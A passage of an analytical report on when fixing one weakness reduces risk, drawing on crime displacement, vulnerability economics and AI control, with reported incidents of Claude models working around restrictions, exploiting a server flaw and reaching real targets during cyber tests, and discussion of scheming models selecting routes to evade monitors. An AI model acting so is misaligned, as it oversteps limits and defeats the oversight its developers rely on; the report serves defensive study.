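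Whether offenders move depends on how badly they want the reward, how many other opportunities they know about, and how different those opportunities are from what they usually do. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel across town because the local supermarket has tagged its wine, but a spammer makes a living from spam and can move to another host without learning new skills. This probably explains much of the difference between the crime studies and the online cases. For AI control, it means that s should be low for a model's occasional slips and high for a model that keeps pursuing the same goal and can see other ways to reach it.

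Benefits can spread because offenders don't know exactly which targets are protected. If they think a police operation covers a whole neighbourhood, they may avoid streets with no extra police. In the formula, this makes s negative. Suppose closing A blocks 100 attempts and also deters 20 attempts on B. At a 5% success rate, one of those 20 would have succeeded, so the fix prevents 11 successes instead of 10. The extra benefit lasts only while attackers overestimate B's defences. An attacker that can test B easily and without being noticed will soon find out that nothing there has changed.

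### Losing a warning sign

A fix can also do harm by removing the defender's best chance of noticing an attacker. Suppose every failed attempt on A sets off an alarm that ends the attack, while failures on B go unnoticed. Each attempt on B has an independent 5% chance of success. An attacker that doesn't know about the alarm starts with A, because it is easier, and succeeds 10% of the time. If the developers close A, the attacker turns to B, where it has a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 64% chance within twenty.

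Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a mild version of this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider could reject as many as 900,000 emails a day for some of its customers simply because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist. Afterwards it caught only about 50,000 a day this way. The volume of email it rejected from blacklisted senders also fell by more than spam as a whole.

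The checks caught less because the spam they were good at catching had gone. Together, the checks that the provider ran before its main filter still removed about 43% of all spam, within the 32% to 56% range seen before the shutdown. But Clayton's data end less than two weeks after the shutdown, so they don't cover spam from the rebuilt botnets.

In the example with A and B, the developers' mistake was removing the alarm along with the weakness. A computer system can refuse a forbidden action and still report that the model asked for it. If the attacker can see that A is closed and won't try it, the developers can replace it with a decoy, which looks like an open route but leads nowhere. Leaving a real weakness in place for its alarm makes sense only if neither option is possible and the other open routes are both poorly watched and hard to fix.

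### Adding new faults

New code, permissions and procedures can fail in their own ways. How much this matters depends on the size of the original improvement. If a fix closes route A completely but opens a new route, D, it still lowers the total risk in both the weakest-link and additive models as long as D is harder than A was. A new route can more easily cancel out a small improvement, such as an extra layer that mostly catches what other layers already catch.

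The one-time codes that British banks send to confirm online purchases gave criminals something new to steal. Fraudsters now trick customers into revealing a code, then use it to add the victim's card to a digital wallet they can spend from. The codes were probably still worth introducing, because a thief now needs both the card details and the code. UK Finance credits the extra checks with reducing the amount stolen per case, and the average loss in card-not-present fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled over the same period, so criminals stole nearly as much in total.

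Developers can lower this risk by removing things where possible, such as a permission the system never needed. This closes some routes and adds hardly any new code that could fail. When a fix has to add something, developers should test the new part as a possible route, as well as checking that the old one is closed.

### Trusting the system too much

Finally, people may respond to a fix by using the system in riskier ways. If a fix halves the chance that a task fails and the developers then give the system three times as many tasks, the expected number of failures rises by 50%. They may also trust it with work where a failure would do more harm, which raises h instead of the number of attempts.

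Using something more because it has become safer can be reasonable, even if total losses rise. British shoppers lost more to online fraud in 2006 than in 2004, although fraud took a smaller share of what they spent, and most of them presumably thought online shopping was still worth it. The same reasoning can justify giving a safer AI system more to do. It is weaker when a failure could be catastrophic, because many of the people harmed would have had no say in the decision and might get little of the benefit.

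A fix gives false assurance if people believe it has reduced the risk more than it has. A team that closes route A may forget that the attacker can switch to route B. Phishers exploit a similar mistake when they use web hosts with trusted names and valid security certificates. The certificate confirms that the connection is encrypted, but some visitors think it means the site is honest.

A developer can avoid most of this by basing new permissions on the risk that remains, not on how much work went into the fix. That means keeping the system's tasks and access as they were until someone has retested the other routes, including any that attackers might start to use only now that the old one is closed.

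## Can a defender run out of routes to close?

The examples so far have had a handful of known routes. A large program also contains flaws that nobody has found yet. Each flaw that would let an attacker in, called a vulnerability, is a route. The value of closing one depends heavily on how many others are left.

Suppose an attacker finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others, and needs only one. If n flaws are open, the additive model's formula for closing one of them becomes

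**marginal value = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹**

With p at 10%, it gives:

| Open flaws | Risk before | Risk after closing one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.9% | 41.0% | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 99.82% | 99.80% | 0.02 points |

Closing one of six flaws is worth about 300 times as much as closing one of sixty. With sixty open, the attacker finds six on average, so closing one makes almost no difference.

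The number of flaws matters less if each one is hard to find. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of sixty flaws, the total risk is 45%, close to the risk from six flaws with a 10% chance each. Closing one of the sixty lowers the risk by 0.55 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the 5.9-point reduction from closing one of the six easier flaws, but far more than the 0.02-point reduction when there are sixty of the easier flaws.

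### Single flaws and whole classes

The security writer Bruce Schneier addressed this question during a debate over whether the US government should fix the flaws it discovers or keep them for its own attacks. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), he argued that every fix improves security if flaws are sparse. If they are plentiful, the ones the Americans find will mostly differ from the ones the Chinese find, so fixing the first set does little about the second.

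Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but favoured fixing nearly all of them, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. If people tend to find the same flaws, the one a defender has just found is more likely than most to be the one an attacker finds next.

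Schneier also pointed to tools and coding practices that remove entire classes of flaw, such as format-string bugs. Some printing functions treat certain characters in text as commands, so a program that passes them a stranger's text unchecked lets the stranger issue commands. These bugs were easy to find and remove, and they have almost disappeared.

Suppose 54 of the 60 flaws in the table are of one kind. A change that removes all 54 at once lowers the risk from 99.8% to 46.9%, a gain of 53 points. If a team closes the same flaws one at a time, the first fix lowers the risk by 0.02 points and the last by 5.3. Halfway through, the team has gained less than three points and might reasonably conclude that the work is pointless. Böhme and Moore's defender faces the same problem, because the whole gain comes only when the eleventh defence is added.

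### When does disclosing a flaw reduce harm?

Fixing a flaw usually means publishing the fix, which shows attackers where the flaw was. They can then exploit the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) works out when disclosure is still worthwhile.

Imagine a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. Disclosing it leads to attacks on people who are slow to update, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher stays silent and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public and costs C_pub as well. With p_r as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected harm only if

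**p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub**

p_r has to exceed 80% if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, but only 20% if they would do four times as much. Rescorla assumed that only attackers would rediscover the flaw, which makes disclosure look better than it is.

A flaw's chance of rediscovery, p_r, can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find. If the supply of flaws is effectively endless, p_r is close to zero and disclosure mostly does harm.

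To estimate p_r, Rescorla used the Goel–Okumoto model from reliability engineering, in which

**rate of discovery at time t = Nbe⁻ᵇᵗ**

where N is the number of flaws at the start and b is the rate at which people find any given one. As they find and fix flaws, fewer are left, so discoveries slow down. The chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within a further time T is 1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ.

If the supply of undiscovered flaws was running low, discoveries should have slowed. Rescorla looked for this slowdown using 1,391 flaws from a public database. Discoveries in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no clear trend as the systems aged. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, discoveries clearly declined only for those from 1999.

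Pooling all the flaws did produce a falling curve, which implied a total of about 1,520 flaws, half of them found within roughly 2.8 years. But pooling exaggerates the fall, because a program released late in the period has not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in it. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Rescorla argued that even if people would eventually find every flaw, harm in the future is preferable to the same harm today. If future harm is discounted at 3% a year, the pooled curve implies that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more harmful than discovery by a researcher. At a 12% discount rate, discovery by an attacker has to be about 52% more harmful. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, since secret attacks seemed to leak out within about a month and the public attacks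 went on much longer.

The failure to rule out a constant rate is weak evidence for one, because the four operating systems had only 39 to 111 flaws each, too few to reveal a gentle decline. The one-month figure is also doubtful for careful attackers, since Schneier thought a flaw could stay secret for a long time if its owner used it stealthily. Rescorla's conclusion covers only the routine publication of new flaws of familiar kinds, not research into new classes of flaw. Rescorla adds in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if developers could fix them without disclosing them.

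### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment looked directly for rediscoveries. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside researchers with 182 flaws. For the flaws credited to several names, Ozment read the researchers' own reports and wrote to them, and confirmed that at least two people had found the flaw independently in 14 cases, or 7.7% of the 182.

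If 7.7% were the total chance of rediscovery, secret attacks would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as public ones to justify disclosure. But Ozment could only count rediscoveries made while Microsoft was preparing a fix, which usually took less than three months. Microsoft also may not have credited every finder. If one in 13 of the remaining flaws were rediscovered every three months, about 80% would be rediscovered within five years. The true figure is probably lower, because people rediscover the easy flaws first and rarely find the remaining ones twice.

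Ozment suggests several reasons for the overlap. Researchers use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When somebody identifies a new class of flaw, many people start looking for examples of it at once. These reasons all conflict with Rescorla's assumption that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next.

### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

Better evidence on whether flaws run out comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and used the record of code changes to find out when each one had entered the system. Rescorla's database didn't reliably show those dates.

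Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version the study began with. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and one fit acceptably. Under that model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the older flaws, which implies about 42 were still hidden. The expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42 days.

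So the supply was shrinking, but slowly. Half of the older flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. New versions also kept adding flaws, which account for the other 53 in the study. At the end, 61% of the code was still unchanged from the first version, so plenty of old code could still contain flaws.

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because it is a favourable case. If even its flaws weren't running out, other systems' flaws probably weren't either. They did find a decline, but it may not carry over to less careful projects. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes might therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them.

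The decline continued. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. In both, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell as the software aged. Newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. The latest versions may also seem safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

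Ozment's first study of OpenBSD gives reason to be cautious about estimates of how many flaws remain. It used 39 flaws found over 30 months in a version released about six months before the one in the later study, with nearly the same code. The two models that fitted the data put the total at about 43 and about 50, so people had apparently found between 79% and 91% of the flaws. The later study, which covered five more years and drew on more databases, counted 87 flaws and estimated that a third of the total had still not been found.

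### Counting flaws that nobody has found

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed finding out whether flaws are sparse or dense with the methods wildlife biologists use to estimate how many frogs live in a pond. Geer had earlier thought flaws scarce enough for the US government to buy up and fix, but in the 2015 article treats the question as open. Geer writes that removing one flaw from six is a 15% improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value.

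The method is called capture–recapture. The biologist catches some frogs, marks them, releases them and later catches a second batch. If marked and unmarked frogs are equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second batch should match the marked share of the pond. Therefore

**estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / number in both**

In Geer's example, the first catch is 41 frogs and the second is 62, of which six are marked. The estimated population is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. Geer prefers a version that corrects for small samples, which gives 377. If the frogs were flaws in a program, two separate searches would have found 97 in total and missed roughly 300.

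The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the two teams use the same tools and find 20 flaws in common instead of six, the estimate drops to 127, though the program is no safer. Teams that search different parts of the code will find few flaws in common, which makes the estimate too high.

Even when teams work separately, their estimate will usually be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, which each team finds 40% of the time, and 900 hard ones, which each team finds 1% of the time. Each team finds about 49 flaws, and about 16 of them are the same, so the formula gives a total of about 149 instead of 1,000. The estimate mostly reflects the easy flaws, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws remain for an attacker who can find the hard ones. The same variation in difficulty makes separately built safeguards fail together in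 Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Geer reports a partial remedy from research on design reviews, which is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one reviewer has found, and the hardest group is the least likely to meet that condition.

The biologist can also estimate the number of frogs without marking any, by removing the first catch, hunting again for the same length of time, and seeing how much smaller the second catch is. If the hunts bring in 78 frogs and then 57, each hunt catches about 27% of the frogs present, so there were about 290 to begin with. Geer thinks the OpenBSD study is best understood this way. With 58 flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 112, compared with the 129 implied by Ozment and Schechter's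 model. This estimate assumes people searched equally hard in both halves, and nobody knows whether they did.

### Is the supply endless?

Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that there are always more flaws to find. The argument starts with Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction, which is a contradiction. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Whether a program can ever break its security policy is such a question, so no general method can find every flaw in every program.

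Spring adds that whether something counts as a flaw depends on the security policy, which differs between organisations and changes over time. A server that answers questions from anyone on the internet may be working as intended at one company and badly exposed at another. Spring therefore recommends spending on distributing fixes quickly and on systems that can withstand a successful attack, while continuing to write careful code.

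The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't settle whether a particular program has any flaws left. Spring acknowledges that specialised tools can check particular properties of particular systems. Even an endless supply of flaws wouldn't make every fix worthless. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding the easiest flaw, a 5% chance of finding the next, 2.5% for the one after that, and so on forever, the chance of finding at least one is 18.7%. Closing the first flaw cuts that to 9.7%, although infinitely many remain. A fix loses its value when there are many other flaws that the attacker is likely to find, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of those there are.

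### Project Glasswing

Until recently, searching for flaws took so much skilled labour that nobody could examine most software closely. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, the number of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

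Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had reported an estimated 23,019 flaws and rated the severity of 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

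Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many in that code. Chauvin's first reason is that nobody had looked for flaws in most of these projects before, so the model found all the easy ones. The second is that severe flaws tend to be easy to spot for anyone who is reading the right code and looking for them.

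If defenders have found about 3,900 serious flaws and these are 70–80% of the total, then between 1,000 and 1,700 are left, or one or two per project. With so few, each further fix would be worth a lot.

Chauvin calls the estimate a best guess and says it's also reasonable to expect each new generation of models to find more elaborate flaws. Mozilla's results with Firefox support that expectation. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. People had searched Firefox's code for years, and Shi and colleagues' records average about 180 flaws a year. Anyone who took the earlier model's results as nearly complete would have been badly wrong, as Ozment was about OpenBSD.

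The growing totals don't show whether a defender can run out of flaws to fix, because they mix new searches of old code with first searches of new code. A better test would be to run a newer model on the same versions of the same projects, with the same budget, and count the severe flaws it finds that earlier searches missed. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, lists the number of flaws as unknown and expects AI to remove the obvious ones first and leave the subtle ones.

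### Finding is faster than fixing

A flaw that a defender has found remains a route until somebody fixes it. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, that its count probably missed some unannounced fixes, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes odd and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details that would explain it.

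The gap between findings and fixes has since widened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. In September, only about a tenth of the findings had reached Anthropic's public ledger, so checking and reporting them probably causes much of the delay.

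Chauvin explains that this matters because attackers are left with only the flaws they have found that defenders have not. If attackers find 50 of 1,000 flaws at random and defenders independently find 5% of the 1,000, attackers keep about 47. If defenders find 90%, attackers keep about five. But attackers lose a flaw only when defenders have fixed it and users have installed the fix. If defenders find 90% and fix 1%, attackers still keep 49 or 50.

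Publishing fixes brings back Rescorla's problem, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Many industrial systems and internet-connected devices rarely or never update. Chauvin expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a rough period in 2026 and 2027.

AI also helps attackers use the flaws they know about. In 2025 the US government added about 240 flaws to its list of those known to be under attack, while about 4,000 received the top severity rating. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to use the rest. If AI gives them that time, p rises for every open flaw. With 60 flaws, raising p from 1% to 10% cuts the value of a single fix from 0.55 points to 0.02. Against a more capable attacker, defenders have to close many flaws at once or remove whole classes of them to get much benefit.

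### Weaknesses in the oversight of a model

Some of the controls on an AI system are ordinary software, such as sandboxes, permissions and logging. If a developer keeps the same code for years and goes on searching it for flaws, it should find new ones less often over time, much as happened with OpenBSD.

The comparison is weaker for the model and for any monitor that is itself a model. Ozment notes that reliability models work only if the software stays mostly the same apart from fixes, the amount of searching is constant or measured, and test conditions match actual use. A new model release breaks the first condition, because retraining can change behaviour throughout the system. Retraining may remove weaknesses that nobody knew about and create new ones. The third condition fails if the model can detect when it is being tested.

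A new release can also make old weaknesses easier to use. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and the current model would find and use each one 1% of the time, for a total risk of 9.6%. The developers fix three, then release a more capable model that would find and use each of the other seven 5% of the time. The risk is now 30%. The fixes were worthwhile, since the risk would otherwise have been 40%, but anyone who tracked only the number of open weaknesses would have thought the system was getting safer.

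Developers in this position can't run out of routes to close, but they can keep the number low. If each release adds a new weaknesses and the developers then find and fix a share f of all those present, the number left after each round settles at

**weaknesses left = a(1 − f)/f**

If each release adds ten weaknesses and developers then fix half of all those present, the number left eventually settles at ten. Fixing 80% leaves between two and three, and fixing 20% leaves 40. In all three cases the developers end up fixing ten per release, so a steady stream of fixes is consistent with either a small or a large number of remaining weaknesses.

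An AI developer that runs a model only on its own servers can change a safeguard everywhere at once without publishing what was wrong, which most software companies can't do. C_pub in Rescorla's condition is then close to zero, so almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the fix. This doesn't apply to models whose weights people have already downloaded, or to safeguards that customers have to install themselves.

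Developers can also search for weaknesses with a model similar to the one they want to control. Chauvin suspects that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws, which would help the defenders. So a model that is a poor monitor of another because the two are similar could be a good red team for the same reason, provided that it searches as hard as the other would. But two red teams built on similar models can't give a fair capture–recapture estimate, because their overlap would make the list of weaknesses look almost complete. To estimate how many weaknesses remain, developers need at least one team that searches in a very different way.

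## Which model fits an AI system, and what do red-team tests show?

The value of fixing one weakness in an AI system depends on its other weaknesses and on whether the system knows which routes to failure are open, whether it chooses among them, whether it can try again after failing, and whether many copies of it share the same weaknesses.

| Fact | If false | If true |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows which routes are open and how easy they are | It may waste attempts on hard or closed routes | It can go straight to the easiest |
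| It chooses among routes | Each route adds its own risk, as in the additive model | Closing one route can send it to another |
| It can retry after failing | Its first choice decides the outcome, as in the weakest-link model | Every route it can reach counts, as in the additive model |
| Many copies share its weaknesses | Copies fail separately | Copies fail together, as in the correlated-failure model |

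A fix can backfire if the system doesn't know which routes are most likely to work. Suppose it makes one attempt, picking at random among the routes that look open, and routes A, B and C again work 10%, 5% and 2% of the time. It succeeds 5.7% of the time. If the developers visibly close route C, the system picks between A and B and succeeds 7.5% of the time. The risk rises by 1.8 percentage points because the system no longer has a one-in-three chance of trying the hardest route. If it can't see that C is closed, it still has that chance of picking C, where it now always fails, so the risk falls to 5%.

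### Mistakes, workarounds and deliberate attempts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, distinguishes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The three fit different models of risk.

An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake isn't looking for a way to do harm, so a permission check that stops the deletion doesn't make the agent more likely to send a confidential email to the wrong person. Preventing one kind of accident doesn't change how often the others happen, so the risks add up and every fix lowers the total.

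An AI system with an unsanctioned strategy has a reason to compare routes. Lynch and colleagues describe systems that pursue their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another AI system or influencing an evaluation. If a failed attempt would expose such a system, it does best to make one attempt on the easiest route. The weakest-link model fits this case, so closing route B is worth nothing while route A stays open.

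But if nobody notices failures, even a scheming model can use every route to failure in turn, and the additive formula applies again. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

It is harder to tell which model fits unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such actions by Claude models into four categories. Two are workarounds, in which Claude met a restriction and found another way to reach its goal. In the third, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In the fourth, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

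An AI system may work around a restriction without intending harm, but developers who block one workaround should still expect it to try another, as a deliberate attacker would. It also has no particular reason to avoid failed attempts, so it may try several. Which model fits an AI system depends more on whether the system is looking for a way around a restriction than on whether it intends damage.

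Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Every route to a real website depends on that access, so removing it closes them all, including any that nobody has found. However, those evaluations can no longer test how a model behaves on the live web.

### One cause, four incidents

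Some earlier incidents mixed deliberate and accidental behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models attacked deliberately because the exercise required it, but they had access to real targets only by accident.

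According to Anthropic, the models never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. They kept to the exercise and in some cases tried to stop it. This looks more like an accident than a plan against the developers. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so a mistaken belief about the setting can't be the whole explanation.

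All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and correcting the internet setting would have prevented all of them. Counting them as four separate routes would therefore undervalue the fix.

One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it. If a successful attack can stay hidden for seven months, failed ones probably can too. In the formula, c is the probability that a failed attempt prevents further attempts, so it would have been close to zero for those tests.

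Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent transcripts and found that models had used various other misconfigurations, which nobody had identified and which fixing the first problem had left open. None of these led to harm outside the sandbox.

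A developer that can't tell which kind of misbehaviour to expect can weight the two models by how likely each is to apply. In the earlier example, closing both B and C was 1.6 percentage points better than halving the risk on A if the risks add up, but five points worse if the attacker gets one attempt. Halving the risk on A is therefore the better choice if the chance of deliberate misbehaviour is above about 24%. That threshold is lower if deliberate failures do more harm.

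### Many copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. They all have the same weights, so a strategy that works for one copy is likely to work for others in the same situation.

A shared weakness makes a set of safeguards less safe, but with copies of an attacker, the effect can go either way. Suppose 100 copies each make one attempt, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success:

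| | Copies succeed independently | Copies all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy succeeds | 63% | 1% |
| Ten or more copies succeed | Less than one in ten million | 1% |

If a single success would be catastrophic, the identical copies are much safer. If serious harm requires ten copies to succeed, for instance because they have to disable ten separate systems, the identical copies are over 100,000 times as dangerous. A fix that removes the identical copies' shared weakness protects against all 100.

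Copies can also share what they learn with each other. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If 100 copies share their results and nobody notices the failures, they are equivalent to one attacker with 100 attempts. A developer should then use the additive model to value fixes, even if each copy gets only one attempt.

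Real copies are neither independent nor identical. In the AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic assessed, nine of 43 runs affected real people or organisations. If each run independently had a 21% chance of doing so, ten runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one such case.

This rate would be badly wrong for other situations. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as those four. The two counts use different definitions, and many of the 9.2 million transcripts probably had nothing to do with hacking. Still, an AI model can be safe on average but unsafe in one kind of situation. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this pattern made separate safeguards fail together.

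### A network with no planted weakness

Red-team tests usually use an attacker instructed to attack. They measure how often an attempt succeeds, which is p in the formulas, but not how often a model would make an attempt unprompted.

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built a weak path into its earlier networks for the model to find, but not into Zero Energy, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the successful models found attack paths that nobody had deliberately put there.

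Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker: the models' own cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because nobody was watching, the model could keep trying after a failed step, losing only time and money. We can infer little from the result about a network whose defenders would notice the first mistake and shut the attacker out.

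AISI's test shows that careful builders can leave routes open without knowing it. If AISI closed one of the paths that GPT-6.2 Astra used and ran the test again, the model might well succeed 12 times out of 12 again. The success rate can't rise above 100%, so attacks that differ greatly in difficulty can have the same rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A fix that raised the typical cost from $168 to $5,000 would leave the success rate unchanged in a test with a large enough budget, but it would still stop an attacker who had only $1,000 to spend.

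### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

AISI also tests safeguards against people who want a model's help with something harmful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort. AISI eventually got through the safeguards of every system it had tested.

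How much a 40-fold increase in effort helps depends on the attacker. If these had been the same system before and after a fix, the fix would have stopped an expert willing to spend one hour but not one willing to spend a whole day. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert did.

The comparison doesn't measure the value of any one fix, because it involves two different systems and companies made several changes over the period. They added several layers of protection, including safety training and live monitoring, and found and repaired weaknesses faster. The comparison also covers biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and basic, widely known methods still worked against some recent systems.

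More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. That makes fixes more worthwhile, because developers can't expect old weaknesses to disappear just because the next model is more capable.

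An outsider can also switch to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what it would cost to get four models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to assist for under $300. Another improvement to Claude Fable 5 therefore does little to stop an attacker who can use any of the four. This doesn't apply to a model acting against its own developer, because the model can't become a different one and faces only that developer's safeguards.

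### Replay the old attack, then send new teams

Suppose a developer asks ten red teams to attack a system, each with the same budget, and six succeed. The developer fixes the weakness they used and runs the old attack ten more times, and it fails every time. Then ten new teams with the same budget attack the repaired system, and five succeed.

The replay's zero can't be compared directly with the earlier 60%, because 60% was the share of teams that found a working attack, while zero is the success rate of an attack that everybody already knew. Before the fix, that attack would probably have worked nearly every time, so a fair replay would compare something like ten out of ten with zero out of ten. This would show that the fix blocks the old attack, but not how much harder the system is to attack, because nobody in the replay looks for another route. The new teams do look, and in their tests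 the gain is ten percentage points.

Replaying old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows when a fix doesn't work or a later update has undone it. Software engineers call this regression testing. OpenAI replayed attacks from earlier rounds against GPT-6 Astra, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers.

A fixed collection of attacks has a similar limitation even when it is large. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who picks one request at random therefore has an 8.5% chance of success, down from 41%. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success falls only from almost 100% to about 99%, and an attacker who already knows which requests still work succeeds against either model.

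The new teams should be adaptive attackers, so the developer should tell them what has changed, or at least let them find out as a real attacker could. If they don't know about the fix, they may waste their budget on the closed route and make the fix look more effective than it is. Whether an AI system could find out about the fix depends on what it can read and test, the first of the four facts.

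The attackers may also improve between the two rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra always did, although the network was the same. If the later teams in the example had better tools and would have beaten the old system eight times out of ten, the fix was really worth 30 percentage points. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old system and randomly assigning teams to the old or new version during the same weeks.

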